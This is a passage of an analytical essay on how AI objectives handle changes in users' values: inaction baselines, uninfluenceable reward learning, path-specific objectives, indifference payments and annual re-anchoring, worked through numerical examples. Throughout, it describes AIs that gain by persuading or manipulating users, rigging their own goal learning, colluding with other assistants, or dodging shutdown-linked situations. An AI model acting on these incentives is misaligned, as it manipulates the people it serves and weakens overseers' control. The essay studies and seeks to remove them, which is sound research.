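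The target can then change as Ana grows, which anchoring doesn't allow, but the AI can't change it, because nothing the AI does can alter what would have happened without the AI.

### Two ways to use the baseline

Carroll and colleagues turn this idea into two objectives. Both use $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, the do-nothing policy that also appears in their definition of influence. Under the natural-shifts objective, the AI maximizes

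$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\sum_{\theta}\mathbb{P}(\theta_t=\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})\;R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]$$

At each step, every frame of mind $\theta$ counts in proportion to the chance that the user would have been in it without the AI.

Suppose there is a probability $q$ that Ana would come to care about animals without the AI. The two plans are then worth

$$M: \; 10(1-q) + 2q = 10 - 8q \qquad\qquad V: \; 6(1-q) + 12q = 6 + 6q$$

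V is better once $q$ exceeds 2/7, or about 29%. Changing Ana's mind in either direction would lower both figures by 1 and gain nothing, so an AI that controls her meals does not try to change it.

But the choice of plan now depends on the AI's estimate of $q$, which concerns a history that never happened. If the AI puts $q$ at 25%, M scores 8 and V scores 7.5, so it chooses M. At 35%, M scores 7.2 and V scores 8.1, so it chooses V.

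The objective also behaves oddly over time, because the AI averages over all the people Ana might have become, including those it can see she didn't become. Suppose she has a 10% chance of changing in each year that she hasn't yet changed. The chance that she would have changed by now is 27% after three years and 34% after four, so the AI switches to V after four years, even if the real Ana is still asking for steak.

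If Ana can overrule the AI, this mismatch gives it a reason to persuade her. At $q = 1/2$, M is worth 6 and V is worth 9. Without persuasion, she is equally likely to insist on either, so the average is 7.5. The AI scores 8 if it persuades her and follows V.

The constrained objective avoids this by serving the real Ana at each step. The AI maximizes the real-time reward, but it may choose only among policies that leave her development as it would have been:

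$$\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta\mid\pi)=\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})$$

At $q = 1/2$, an AI that doesn't affect any part of the path of Ana's cognitive states, $\xi^\theta$, can follow M if she stays the same and V if she changes. The plan is then worth 10 or 12 to her, an average of 11. The natural-shifts AI would give her V in both cases, which is worth 6 or 12 to her, an average of 9.

The natural-shifts objective can also lead the AI to act harmfully. Without the AI, Derek never becomes a poet and so never loses his ambition to be one. The objective therefore uses his initial values, and the AI still pushes him into a life he will dislike. Clickbait causes a similar problem because users never see any in the baseline, so they never lose their trust in the service, and the AI keeps showing it to them.

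The constrained objective prevents both results, but it is so strict that in most of the paper's examples doing nothing is the only optimal policy. Planning someone's meals for years will affect her outlook at least slightly. If Ana's chance of coming to care about animals would be 30% without the AI and 31% with it, the AI may not plan her meals unless it also nudges that chance back down to 30%, which most people would still consider influencing her.

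### Unchanged odds can hide manipulation

The constraint fixes the odds of each path Ana's values could take, but not the circumstances in which she takes it. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) show why this matters with a chess example in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. An AI will play white or black depending on a coin toss, and it earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two rewards so that it earns the point if its opponent wins. The chance that it ends up with a reward for a white victory is one half either way, but it makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

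An AI under the constrained objective could influence Ana in a similar way. It could ensure that she comes to care about animals only if she moves near a good greengrocer, and stays fond of meat if she moves near a good butcher. Her overall chance of changing would be the same as without the AI.

Armstrong and colleagues separate two conditions that are easy to confuse. Their subject is an AI that learns its goal while acting on it. The learning process is unriggable if nothing the AI does can change, on average, which goal it will learn. It is uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts about the world that the AI can discover but not affect:

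$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

Here $R$ is a possible goal, $h$ is everything the AI has done and observed, and $\mu$ is a way the world might be. The AI's experience is relevant to its goal only as evidence about which world it is in.

The paper's main example is a child who will take up whichever career a parent recommends. Banking would bring the child a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1.

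| What the parents would answer | Effect of asking | Type of process |
|---|---|---|
| The mother says banker and the father says doctor | The child picks a career by picking a parent | Riggable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | The odds are even, but the answer can depend on which parent the child asks | Unriggable but influenceable |
| They agree, and both answers are equally likely | The child finds out what they both think | Uninfluenceable |

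Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the chess example shows that the reverse isn't true. Riggable processes are worse. In a simulation where both parents would say doctor, the AI avoided asking either of them. As long as it hadn't asked, it gave each career half the weight, so it collected the banker's money and credited itself with 4.9 points, although it had earned −0.1 by the correct goal. An AI that learned Ana's values this way might avoid the subject of farming whenever it expected an inconvenient answer.

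Designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable with a counterfactual. Suppose they tell an AI to pursue whatever goal is in a certain envelope an hour from now. The AI can write its own goal and put it in the envelope. If they instead tell it to pursue the goal that would have been in the envelope if they had never switched the AI on, it gains nothing by doing this.

This is the inaction baseline again. One drawback is that designers have to settle a great deal in advance because, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge, a process that people can modify while the AI is running will almost certainly be riggable. If Ana announces in the fifth year that she now cares about animals, the AI treats her announcement only as evidence of what would have been in the envelope. If she got the idea from the AI, her announcement is poor evidence, and she can't correct the AI by insisting.

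### Cutting the path through the user's values

The designers could also change how the AI scores its own actions, so that it gets no credit for results it achieves by changing Ana. To do that, they need to know how each action leads to a score. A causal influence diagram shows this, with squares for the AI's decisions, diamonds for what it maximizes and circles for everything else. A solid arrow runs from a cause to its effect, and a dotted arrow into a decision marks information the AI has when it decides.

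When an AI serves Ana's final values, its decision can affect its score along one path through her dinner and another through her values. Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, look for tampering incentives along such paths. An AI may have a reason to control anything on a path from its decision to its score, except things that affect the score only through the AI's own later decisions, because it can use those only as information. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) tests for this kind of incentive by asking whether the AI's choice of Ana's values would matter to its score if it could set them separately from everything else its action affects.

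Anchoring cuts the path through Ana's values by replacing them with a fixed copy. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, develop a general method that includes anchoring as a special case. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it, and they give political beliefs as a possible example. The AI then scores an action $a$ by

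$$\mathcal{U}(a,\,Z_{\bar a})$$

where $Z$ is the delicate part and $\bar a$ is a default action. The AI counts what $a$ does to the rest of the world, but fills in Ana's values as they would be under the default. Designers can work out those values by simulating a default policy they trust, by assuming some rule for how values normally develop, or by holding them at their present level.

The paper's simplest test involves an ice-cream cone that will melt if the AI takes the long way round. A person is blocking the short way, which runs beside a river. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, so an ordinary AI pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The path-specific AI scores each plan as if the person will stay where they are, so pushing earns no extra points and it takes the long way.

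If the person is already in the river, the AI takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues regard this as an advantage because the AI adapts to changes it didn't set out to cause. Suppose Ana's AI holds her values fixed at their current level each time it makes a decision. At first M scores 10, and trying to persuade her can only lose a point, because the AI counts her values as unchanged however persuasive it is. If she later comes to care about animals, the AI starts from her new values and follows V, which scores 12.

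The AI also adapts to changes it caused by accident. When the researchers made it act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes knocked the person into the river and then took the short way. Its average score rose from 1 to 1.43. Ana's AI would likewise adopt any new values it had accidentally given her. Holding her values at their present level also leads to poor planning, since the AI might fill her freezer with a year's supply of meat the week before she stops eating it. Simulating how her values would develop under the default avoids that problem, and Farquhar and colleagues consider simulation the most principled choice.

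But experiments alone can't measure these scores beyond a single step. Ana's dinner affects the AI's score directly and may also affect her values, which affect later scores. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to serve her one dinner while her values developed as if she had eaten another. Designers therefore need either a simulation or assumptions they can't test.

### Estimating the missing history

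Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) aim to build such a simulation in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They train a neural network on records of what a recommender showed people and what those people chose. The network learns how people's preferences change from one choice to the next. Before releasing a new recommender, developers can use the network to predict how the recommender would affect those preferences.

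The researchers then compare the predicted preferences with two other sets that they trust somewhat more: the user's initial preferences, and the preferences the user would have developed if the recommender had shown items at random, which stands in for having no recommender. In penalized training, the system is still rewarded for engaging the user it has influenced, but it is rewarded equally for choices that would have engaged the user under each of the other two sets of preferences.

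The test used simulated users, because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly. The network learned from 7,500 ten-step histories. The table gives the average total scores of two recommenders that planned ahead, in the version where both could train directly on the simulated users.

| Who judges the recommendations | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The user the recommender has influenced | 7.49 | 5.28 |
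| The initial user | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| The user after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the recommender pushed nearly everyone towards the same preferences, which made their choices easier to predict. With the penalty, people's preferences stayed much closer to the two comparisons, and engagement fell by about 30%. When the recommenders had to train on the neural network's imitation of the users, the sums were 3.36 and 15.52, so the method still worked despite errors in the estimated history.

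The sums are weak evidence that users were better off, since the penalized system was trained to maximize that same sum. The researchers also designed the simulated users so that a system could gain by manipulating them. The experiment shows that the method can detect and reduce this kind of manipulation where it exists, but it doesn't show how common such manipulation is.

A large enough gain under the changed values can also outweigh a penalty. Suppose Ana would never change by herself, so her initial and unaided values are the same. With equal weights, leaving her alone and following M scores 10 by each of the three standards, or 30. Persuading her and following V scores 11 + 5 + 5, or 21. But if the changed Ana valued V at 25 instead of 12, persuading her would score 24 + 5 + 5, or 34, so the AI would persuade her.

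Because Kosoy's protocol has access to the user's whole policy, it would in principle give the AI better information for the estimate. The AI would still have to work out what would have happened to Ana without it, including which friends she would have made and which books she would have happened to pick up.

### Influence without an incentive

Removing an AI's incentive to influence people doesn't stop it from influencing them. Farquhar and colleagues show this with another simulated recommender, which earned a point for each click. Users became more interested in whatever it showed them. All three versions of the path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. An accurate recommender keeps showing people the topics they already like, which narrows their tastes whether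 or not it has an incentive to narrow them.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore add that, for safety, the delicate part of the world must be stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. They compare it to a puzzle box that opens easily if you press the right spots but stays shut if you use it as a mallet. People's values may or may not be stable in this way, and the researchers know of no way to prove that they are.

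Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition of incentive for this reason. Suppose designers reward an AI only for acting as randomly as possible, and random behaviour unsettles its users. On the causal account, the AI has no incentive to unsettle them, because the reward doesn't depend on their state of mind. On the broader definition it does, because every policy that maximises the reward unsettles them. The causal definition is useful for finding out whether an AI would look for better ways to manipulate Ana, and the broader one for predicting what will happen to her.

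How much happens to her depends partly on how easily AI changes people's minds. The first experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured this for AI that was trying to persuade. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation took 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral.

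Ordinary people recruited online moved opinions by 4.7 points relative to that group. Elite competitive debaters, who included four world champions and had helped choose the topics, moved them by 8.3 points. The AI moved them by about 13 points, 4.6 more than the debaters did. In a later experiment, it was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

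The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human message length and writing speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

These results concern AI used to persuade people, so they don't show whether people's values are stable in Farquhar and colleagues' sense. Most of them also concern opinions about policies, which people may hold less firmly than their basic values. But an AI that plans Ana's meals for years changes what she does every day, and people often come to value what they are used to doing.

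Even a small effect can change the AI's choice when its rule has a threshold. Suppose designers estimate $q$ from other people, all of whom use AI assistants, and the assistants have raised the share who come to care about animals from 28% to 29%. The AI then chooses V for Ana, though it would have chosen M using the correct figure of 28%.

### When the unaided change is worse

People's values don't necessarily improve when AI leaves them alone. The baseline includes the effects of advertising, bad company and chance, so it counts drift as well as growth. The rule sorts changes by whether the AI caused them, which doesn't show whether they are legitimate.

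Suppose the sect would have caught and brainwashed Victor on his way to a restaurant, but he stayed at home because his AI had planned dinner. Without the AI, he would now adore the sect's leader. The natural-shifts objective therefore requires the AI to serve the preferences he would have had as a follower, although the real Victor never joined the sect and would be horrified.

A defender can reply that the rule is meant only to stop the AI from corrupting its own target, and that other safeguards should handle other dangers. That is reasonable for a meal planner, but less so for a very powerful AI, which would carry out the sect's wishes on a larger scale than the sect could.

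The designers could exclude brainwashing from the baseline, so that the AI serves Victor as he would have been without either the AI or the sect. But then they need to decide which other influences to exclude. Ana's friend persuaded her to care about animals, and an advertiser might have changed her mind back. To treat the friend's influence differently from the advertiser's, the designers need a test of acceptable influence, which the baseline was supposed to make unnecessary.

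### Tutors and sparring partners

Carroll and colleagues mainly object that both objectives give up on AI helping people improve their values beyond what they would have managed by themselves. Suppose Ana asks her AI to argue with her once a week because she wants to hear the best case against her views. She has a 10% chance of coming to care about animals without these debates and a 60% chance with them.

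The natural-shifts AI uses the 10%, which makes M worth 9.2 and V worth 6.6, so it keeps serving meat to a woman who, more likely than not, now values that plan at 2. Using the 60% would make M worth 5.2 and V worth 9.6. The constrained AI would refuse to debate with her at all, because the debates alter the odds. Nina's mathematics tutor has the same problem, because a good tutor would change her attitude to mathematics.

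If AI persuades mainly by supplying information, as Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest, the rule could discard many changes that people have good reason to keep, because an argument is just as good coming from an AI as from a friend. The results concern the quantity of information, though, and don't show that it was accurate.

One reply is to choose a more helpful default. Farquhar and colleagues' method allows any default policy the designers trust, so the designers could compare the AI with a good reference library instead of with nothing. If Ana would have found the same arguments in the library, her new values count. The AI still gains nothing by steering her, because its actions don't affect how her values would have changed with the library.

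This is better than doing nothing, but the designers must decide which arguments the library contains, how it answers vague questions and whether it ever volunteers anything. These choices could determine what Ana ends up eating, just as the idealized Ana's view depended on which argument she heard last. A library also can't notice that Ana keeps avoiding the same question, as a good sparring partner would.

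### Several AIs at once

Ana's AI can also influence her indirectly, by persuading a friend who then persuades her. A correct estimate of the baseline would exclude the resulting change, though tracing influence through several people is much harder than checking a transcript of what the AI said to her.

When two AIs influence the same user, even an accurate estimate of how she would have changed without one of them can't rule out AI influence. Suppose one assistant plans Ana's weekday meals and another plans her weekends, and both show her the same film about farming. Either showing would have been enough to change her values. Each assistant correctly concludes that she would have changed without it, because the other also showed her the film, so both serve values that the two of them produced.

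The assistants can even gain by doing this on purpose. Suppose Ana would not change on her own, persuading her lowers an assistant's own score by 1, and each assistant treats the other's behaviour as given when calculating its baseline. If neither persuades her, each follows M and scores 10. If only the weekday assistant persuades her, its own target does not change and it scores 9, while the weekend assistant can follow V and score 12, because Ana now values V at 12. If both persuade her, each scores 11.

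This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each assistant does better by leaving Ana alone whatever the other does, so the rule works as long as they choose independently. But both do better if both persuade her than if neither does, and two copies of the same model are likely to reason alike. Superrational cooperation, which might help Ana's successive selves treat each other fairly, would here help her assistants manipulate her.

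Designers could prevent this by defining the baseline as a world in which neither assistant acts. To cover every AI that might cooperate in this way, or simply reinforce the others' influence, they would have to imagine a world without any of those AIs.

### When everyone uses AI

Nobody will be able to observe the world in which the AI did not influence the user. Researchers already disagree about a smaller version of this problem when they ask whether social media algorithms amplify certain kinds of content. According to Carroll and colleagues, researchers have compared these algorithms with feeds that show the newest posts first, other recommenders, random posts and no platform. The choice of comparison can change whether a feed looks harmful.

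In a randomized trial, designers can give an assistant to half of a large group and compare how the two halves' values develop. This estimates the assistant's average effect on people like Ana, but not how Ana's own values would have developed without it. AI will also influence the half without the assistant. They will have friends who use one, read articles that AI helped to write, and vote in elections that AI influenced, and in Hackenburg and colleagues' study the control group itself talked to a chatbot.

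Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction is hard to define in practice, but they still find the idea useful for analysis. They think designers should be especially cautious about influence where they can't say what inaction would look like. That is sensible advice about whether to build a system, but an AI that targets the baseline needs an estimate of it.

The estimate gets harder as time passes. After a week, the Ana who never had an AI would be much like the real one. After twenty years, she might have a different job, husband and children, and the AI would be planning the real Ana's dinner to suit that other Ana.

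The designers could restart the comparison every year from Ana as she is at that point, so the AI has to estimate only one missing year at a time. But any change it caused last year would then count as her own. If the AI maximizes its total over several years and can foresee the restart, it also has a reason to influence her again. If it persuades her in the first year, it scores 9 that year by following M and 12 in the second year by following V, for a total of 21, compared with 20 if it leaves her alone.

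Restarting does not help someone who has never lived without AI. If a girl has had an AI tutor since she was four, there may be no fact about what she would value at thirty without one.

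## Whether any rule can allow growth and remove the incentive to manipulate

A rule that serves the values people would have had without AI has no baseline for someone who has never lived without it. Each of the other rules either shuts out some growth the user would welcome or gives the AI a reason to interfere. There is a general argument for thinking that every rule must do one or the other.

1. If the target doesn't depend on the user after the starting moment, none of her later changes counts in its own right.
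2. If the target depends on something the AI can affect, and some values are easier to satisfy than others, an AI that optimizes for the target gains by affecting it.
3. A rule that admits only good changes needs a standard for them. A fixed standard freezes the user's idea of a good change, and a standard she can revise is itself worth influencing.

Let $B(\theta)$ be the highest score an AI can get by serving someone with values $\theta$, and let $c$ be what it loses by changing her. An AI that serves whatever values she ends up with gains by moving her from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ if

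$$B(\theta') - c > B(\theta)$$

For Ana, $B$ is 10 before she comes to care about animals and 12 afterwards, and $c$ is 1, so the AI gains. The inaction baseline avoids this by tying the target to a history the AI can't influence, but then the real Ana's growth counts only where it matches that history.

### Standards for standards

Suppose Ana's AI follows her new values unless it talked her into them, and she can revise this rule. The AI can then gain from changing her values only if it persuades her twice, once about animals and once about the rule. The change is worth 11 to the AI and leaving her alone is worth 10, so it will persuade her to relax the rule whenever doing so loses it less than one point.

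The designers could add a second rule about how Ana may revise the first, and a third about the second. If manipulation would gain the AI 1 point and getting round each rule takes away 0.4, one rule leaves a gain of 0.6, two leave 0.2, and three turn the gain into a loss. So enough rules could deter manipulation without an unchangeable one at the top. Countries protect their constitutions in a similar way, by making amendments slow and difficult. But three rules wouldn't deter an AI that stood to gain a thousand points, and Ana would also have to get through all of them whenever she honestly changed her mind.

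Other people may want to influence the standard too. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) discusses AI systems that take their values from free text. People asked to describe their values often write slogans such as "Family Values", which can express loyalty to a political side or stand for a detailed view about child welfare. Since anyone can add anything to the text, lobbyists can use it to redirect the AI. If Ana's standard were free text that could be revised, a meat company would have as much reason to try to influence it as her AI would.

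### Paying the AI to be indifferent

The premise that an AI gains by changing its user is false if the designers cancel the gain. Armstrong's earlier proposal did this in Ana's case by subtracting 2 points when she changed. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) develops a general version and illustrates it with a robot at a concert venue.

The robot gives wristbands to adults at the door and later serves drinks at the bar. Half the visitors are adults, and the robot's impression of whether a visitor is an adult is right two times in three. It loses a point if it asks for ID. A person checks 1% of the visitors the robot didn't ask for ID, corrects any wrong wristband and takes a point off the robot for each one. At the bar, the robot earns a point for serving someone with a wristband and loses one for serving someone without one.

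With only the door rewards, the robot would go by its impression of each visitor's age. It gives everyone a wristband when it has both sets of rewards, because this earns an average of 0.99 points per visitor, while honest judgement earns about 0.50. Like Ana's new values, the wristband determines what will count as success later.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is a payment at the moment the AI switches from one reward function, $R$, to another, $R'$:

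$$C = (\text{best expected score from now on by } R) - (\text{expected score from now on by } R')$$

After the switch, the AI receives its score under $R'$ plus $C$, which together equal the best score it could have expected under $R$. Before the switch, it therefore does best by pursuing $R$ as if no switch were coming. Afterwards, $C$ is fixed, so it does best by pursuing $R'$. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove this for a switch at a set time. The robot goes back to judging visitors by their looks, and it still serves anyone with a wristband at the bar.

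The same reasoning works if Ana's change of mind triggers the switch. If her new values make the meatless plan worth 12, the adjustment to the AI's score is −2. If they make it worth only 8, the adjustment is +2. Either way, the AI ends up with 10 if she changes by herself, and it loses a point if it pushes her toward or away from the change. The AI follows the meatless plan once she has changed, so this rule lets her grow and gives the AI no reason to interfere. The premise is therefore false as a general claim.

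Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that the payment is unstable, because an AI that deleted it would expect neither to gain nor to lose. They suggest letting the AI keep a small share of its score by $R'$, so that it has a reason to keep the payment in place. But this brings back some of the incentive to manipulate. Suppose the share is 5%. If persuading Ana takes 1 point off each score, it is worth 9 + 0.05 × 11 = 9.55, so the AI leaves her alone. If it takes off only 0.5, persuading her is worth 9.5 + 0.05 × 11.5, or about 10.08, and the AI does it.

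*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines similar compensation for an AI with a shutdown button. If the compensation equals what the AI could expect once it has reached a situation where someone might press the button, the AI may still avoid that situation. In Ana's case, the situation could be a visit to a farm. Suppose the trip disrupts the household enough to lower the outcome to 9.8, even if she comes home unchanged. The compensation makes up for her new values but not for the disruption, so the AI prefers her to stay at home. If the designers also compensate for the disruption, the AI is indifferent, and its objective no longer determines whether it encourages her to go or talks her out of it.

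The compensatory reward also treats every change in values alike. If a sect is about to brainwash Victor, his AI will score the same whether or not the sect succeeds, unless his initial values count the brainwashing itself as a loss. If the sect does succeed, the AI will then serve Victor's new values. The designers still need a standard that excludes his change and allows Ana's.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe how to avoid payments by counting the robot's bar score only for visitors whom the person checks. The robot can't tell in advance who they will be, so it judges every visitor honestly, as if the person were going to check. This works because the ID card records a fact that the robot can't change, but Ana has no comparable record of her values.

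### AIs that can't exploit the opportunity

An AI might also fail to gain from manipulation because it doesn't seek gains from changing its user's values, as with path-specific objectives, or because it can't plan far enough ahead. An AI trained over five steps won't learn a method of influence that takes six. But Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender whose developers lengthen its planning horizon to stop it using clickbait, and it then learns that it can make users addicted.

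They also construct a case in which leaving the user alone earns 1 point per step, while influencing the user earns −10, −10, 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each step. Over five steps, influence earns 4 points and leaving the user alone earns 5. Over six steps, the totals are 10 and 6. Influence continues to earn more up to 15 steps, but at 16 it earns 15 points against 16. A developer who checked the best policy at five and twenty steps would find no incentive to influence the user, and could then release the system with a horizon of ten, where influence earns more.

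Limits on ability are also temporary. AI can already out-persuade elite debaters, and developers are working to make it plan further ahead.

### A standard that costs little to freeze

The last premise treats any fixed standard as a serious loss, but how serious the loss is depends on how much the standard excludes. Suppose Ana's new values count unless somebody lied to her to produce them or prevented her from leaving. She is unlikely ever to want to repeal this rule. It would accept what she learned from an afternoon with a sow and her piglets, which a rule that allowed only facts and arguments would reject. It would also exclude Victor's new values, because he couldn't leave the room.

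A rule this minimal doesn't stop the AI from showing Ana accurate, upsetting footage every evening until she changes her mind. The designers could require a balanced selection, but people who disagree about animals will also disagree about what counts as balanced. Each addition that prevents more manipulation also makes the rule more likely to contain something Ana would later want to reconsider.

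The thin rule works better combined with the payments. If the AI gains nothing from any change in Ana's values, the rule only has to cover accidents and other people's influence, not every clever way the AI could steer her. The combination would still exclude some good changes. For example, a friend might lie to get Ana to a clinic, and she might be grateful for the rest of her life for the values she formed there. That seems a small loss, but the designers would need an AI that actually pursues the objective they wrote, and payments that match its own estimates of what each change is worth.

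### Fixing the values again every year

A more practical idea is to update the anchor from time to time. The designers could record Ana's values every January and have the AI serve that record until the next one. The AI would then take account of her growth within a year.

An AI that never plans beyond the next January gains nothing by changing what the user will say then, but one that plans further can gain by persuading her early, as it could when the designers restarted the inaction baseline every year. Carroll and colleagues warn that even an AI with no such plan can entrench its user's values. Influenced Bob would renew his order for conspiracy content every January, and each new record would make the order look like his considered choice.

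Slow updating might reduce the gain. Suppose that each year the AI moves its target only part of the way from the old values towards Ana's current ones. The table shows the results for three speeds, using the original figures and an AI that controls her meals.

| Share of the gap the AI closes each year | When persuading her has paid off | When the AI switches plans if she changes by herself | Its ten-year score if she changes by herself |
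|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Year 2 | Year 2 | 118 |
| 50% | Year 5 | Year 2 | 112 |
| 10% | Year 25 | Year 5 | 89 |

At 10%, an AI that plans ten years ahead has no reason to persuade her to change, because the new values count for too little in that time. But it would score 100 if she never changed, so it now has a reason to stop her from changing on her own. It scores 99 if it talks her out of changing and 89 if it lets her change. Slow updating has therefore replaced the incentive to change her values with an incentive to preserve them. Some speed between 10% and 50% would remove both incentives for this AI, but it would be the wrong speed for an AI that plans over a different period or a user with different values.

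### Following what the user wants now

Some writers on alignment distinguish static from dynamic alignment. A statically aligned AI pursues what people wanted when its developers trained it, and a dynamically aligned AI pursues whatever they currently want. The request "bring me the plant with the most flowers" is ambiguous in a similar way. If somebody brings in a plant with more flowers after the request is made, the request could mean either the original plant or the new one.

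The case for dynamic alignment is that the AI would follow its users' wishes as they changed and accept correction, including an instruction to shut down. A statically aligned AI might stop accepting correction once its users' wishes differed from the ones it had learned. But static alignment may be the more likely result of training, since the AI has to learn only one set of wishes rather than keep track of changing ones. Developers may also find it hard to tell which kind they have built. The two behave alike until people's wishes change, so a test would have to convince the AI that those wishes had changed.

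Both static and dynamic AIs can have a reason to influence people. The static AI benefits if people keep their old wishes, because they are then more likely to cooperate with it. The dynamic AI benefits if people's wishes become easy to satisfy. One argument for the dynamic AI is that it would leave people a choice among many easy wishes, while the static AI would hold them to a single set. This argument is weak if the easiest wishes to satisfy are those of someone who has given up on most things.

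"Pursue whatever she wants at the time" can mean the real-time objective, under which the AI turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. It can also mean that the AI judges the whole future at each moment by the values Ana has at that moment. At time $t$, the AI scores each of the next $H$ steps by $R_{\theta_t}$ and picks the action with the highest expected total.

This amounts to re-anchoring at every step, and Carroll and colleagues work out its effects in their examples. A system that does this leaves Bob alone while he is in his natural state. It nudges Diana to exercise when she has energy and leaves her on the couch when she is tired, whereas plain anchoring had to do one or the other every time. It still pushes Derek to become a poet, but it stops encouraging him once he hates the life, and it would push him again if his ambition then returned. It also keeps giving clickbait to users who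 haven't yet become disillusioned with it.

This is clearly the better of the two readings, because it gives the AI nothing to gain from making a user easier to please. But like plain anchoring, it leads the AI to keep Bob a conspiracy theorist if he already is one, and to try to stop Ana from changing if she can overrule the AI. An AI that ignored the possibility of change wouldn't try to stop her, but it would plan badly for her.

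### A simulated society that falls behind

An AI can also slow people's growth without gaining anything by it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) models this with 1,000 simulated people, each with an AI assistant. It represents each person's values as a point in a 60-dimensional space. Another point, called the environment, represents the values that would serve the person best in current conditions. This point usually drifts slowly but sometimes jumps.

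Leaving out random exploration and the pull of their neighbours, a person's values $u$ and the assistant's picture of them $m$ change at each step by

$$\Delta u = \alpha(m - u) + w(e - u) \qquad\qquad \Delta m = \lambda(u - m)$$

Here $e$ is the environment, $w$ is how fast people learn from it, and $\lambda$ is how fast the assistant updates its picture of the person's values. The researchers call $\alpha$ "alignment strength", but in the equations it is how strongly the assistant pulls on the person. Because the assistant's picture is an average of the person's past values, it always pulls them back toward those values.

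If the environment drifts at a steady speed, the assistant's picture ends up $1/\lambda$ steps behind the person. The person has to learn fast enough to keep up with the drift and to overcome the assistant's pull, and ends up behind the environment by

$$\frac{1}{w}\Big(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\Big) \text{ steps}$$

The researchers' default for $w$ is 0.05, which gives these lags.

| Assistant's pull $\alpha$ | Assistant's updating speed $\lambda$ | Person's lag in steps |
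|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 220 |

An assistant with a weak pull and a very old picture of its user therefore does more harm than one with a strong pull and a fairly recent picture. Simulations by Tomašev and colleagues show a similar pattern after sudden jumps. The time people took to regain 90% of their previous well-being rose sharply when $\alpha$ was above 0.25 and $\lambda$ below 0.1. After a very large jump, people whose assistants had a pull of 0.1 recovered quickly, but those with a pull of 0.5 stayed badly adapted. They also kept using their assistants, because people in the model trust an assistant that agrees with them. Since these assistants still agreed with their users, nothing warned the users that they and their assistants were both out of date.

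The lag can spread to society if institutions follow what people currently value. If institutions respond as fast as people learn, I calculate from the researchers' formula that society would change at half the speed of the outside pressures when there is no AI, at a third of that speed with the default assistants, and at a seventh with a pull of 0.5.

One proposal is for assistants to ease their pull when the person is far from the environment. In a simulated jump, this wasn't enough by itself, because the assistant kept its old picture and pulled the person back once its pull returned. The approach worked when the assistant also updated faster.

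These results depend heavily on the assumptions. The assistants in the model don't optimize anything, so it can't show whether fast updating would give an AI an incentive to manipulate people. The assistants can only pull people towards their past, so unsurprisingly the best pull is zero. The model also treats the environment as right by definition. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that it can't distinguish useful change from harmful change, and that a strong anchor might protect people if, for example, support for human rights were eroding. The proposed remedy has the same problem, since a real assistant would need a measure of how far its user was from the right values. An assistant that did optimize could gain by influencing that measure.

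### Limits on change in place of a target

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes that designers govern how preferences develop instead of looking for the right fixed preferences. It divides preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and lasting values. In this proposal, the AI works towards its best estimate of the person's well-being, but only in ways that satisfy five constraints.

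| Constraint | What it requires | What designers must still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The person's wants, goals, identity and values don't conflict too much over time | How to measure conflict |
| Reflective endorsement | The person at the end doesn't much wish things had gone differently | When the end is |
| Bounded influence | Preferences stay close to those the person would have had under a baseline | The baseline and the limit |
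| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors behind the person's preferences don't grow, on average | What counts as an error |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The AI keeps more options open when it is less sure what the person wants | How to measure options |

Victor would satisfy reflective endorsement, because that rule is a form of approval afterwards. Bounded influence provides most of the protection against manipulation. Let $w$ again be the weight Ana gives to animals, from 0 to 1. The AI's best plan is worth 10 at $w = 0$ and falls to about 7.7 at 2/7 before rising again, so the AI gains from persuading her only if it takes her past 5/6. If it may not move her more than 0.8 from where she would otherwise be, it gains nothing by persuading her. She can still reach 1 by herself. A limit can therefore remove the incentive without freezing her values, provided that the AI doesn't gain from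 small changes. If every small shift made her a little easier to satisfy, the AI would move her as far as the limit allowed.

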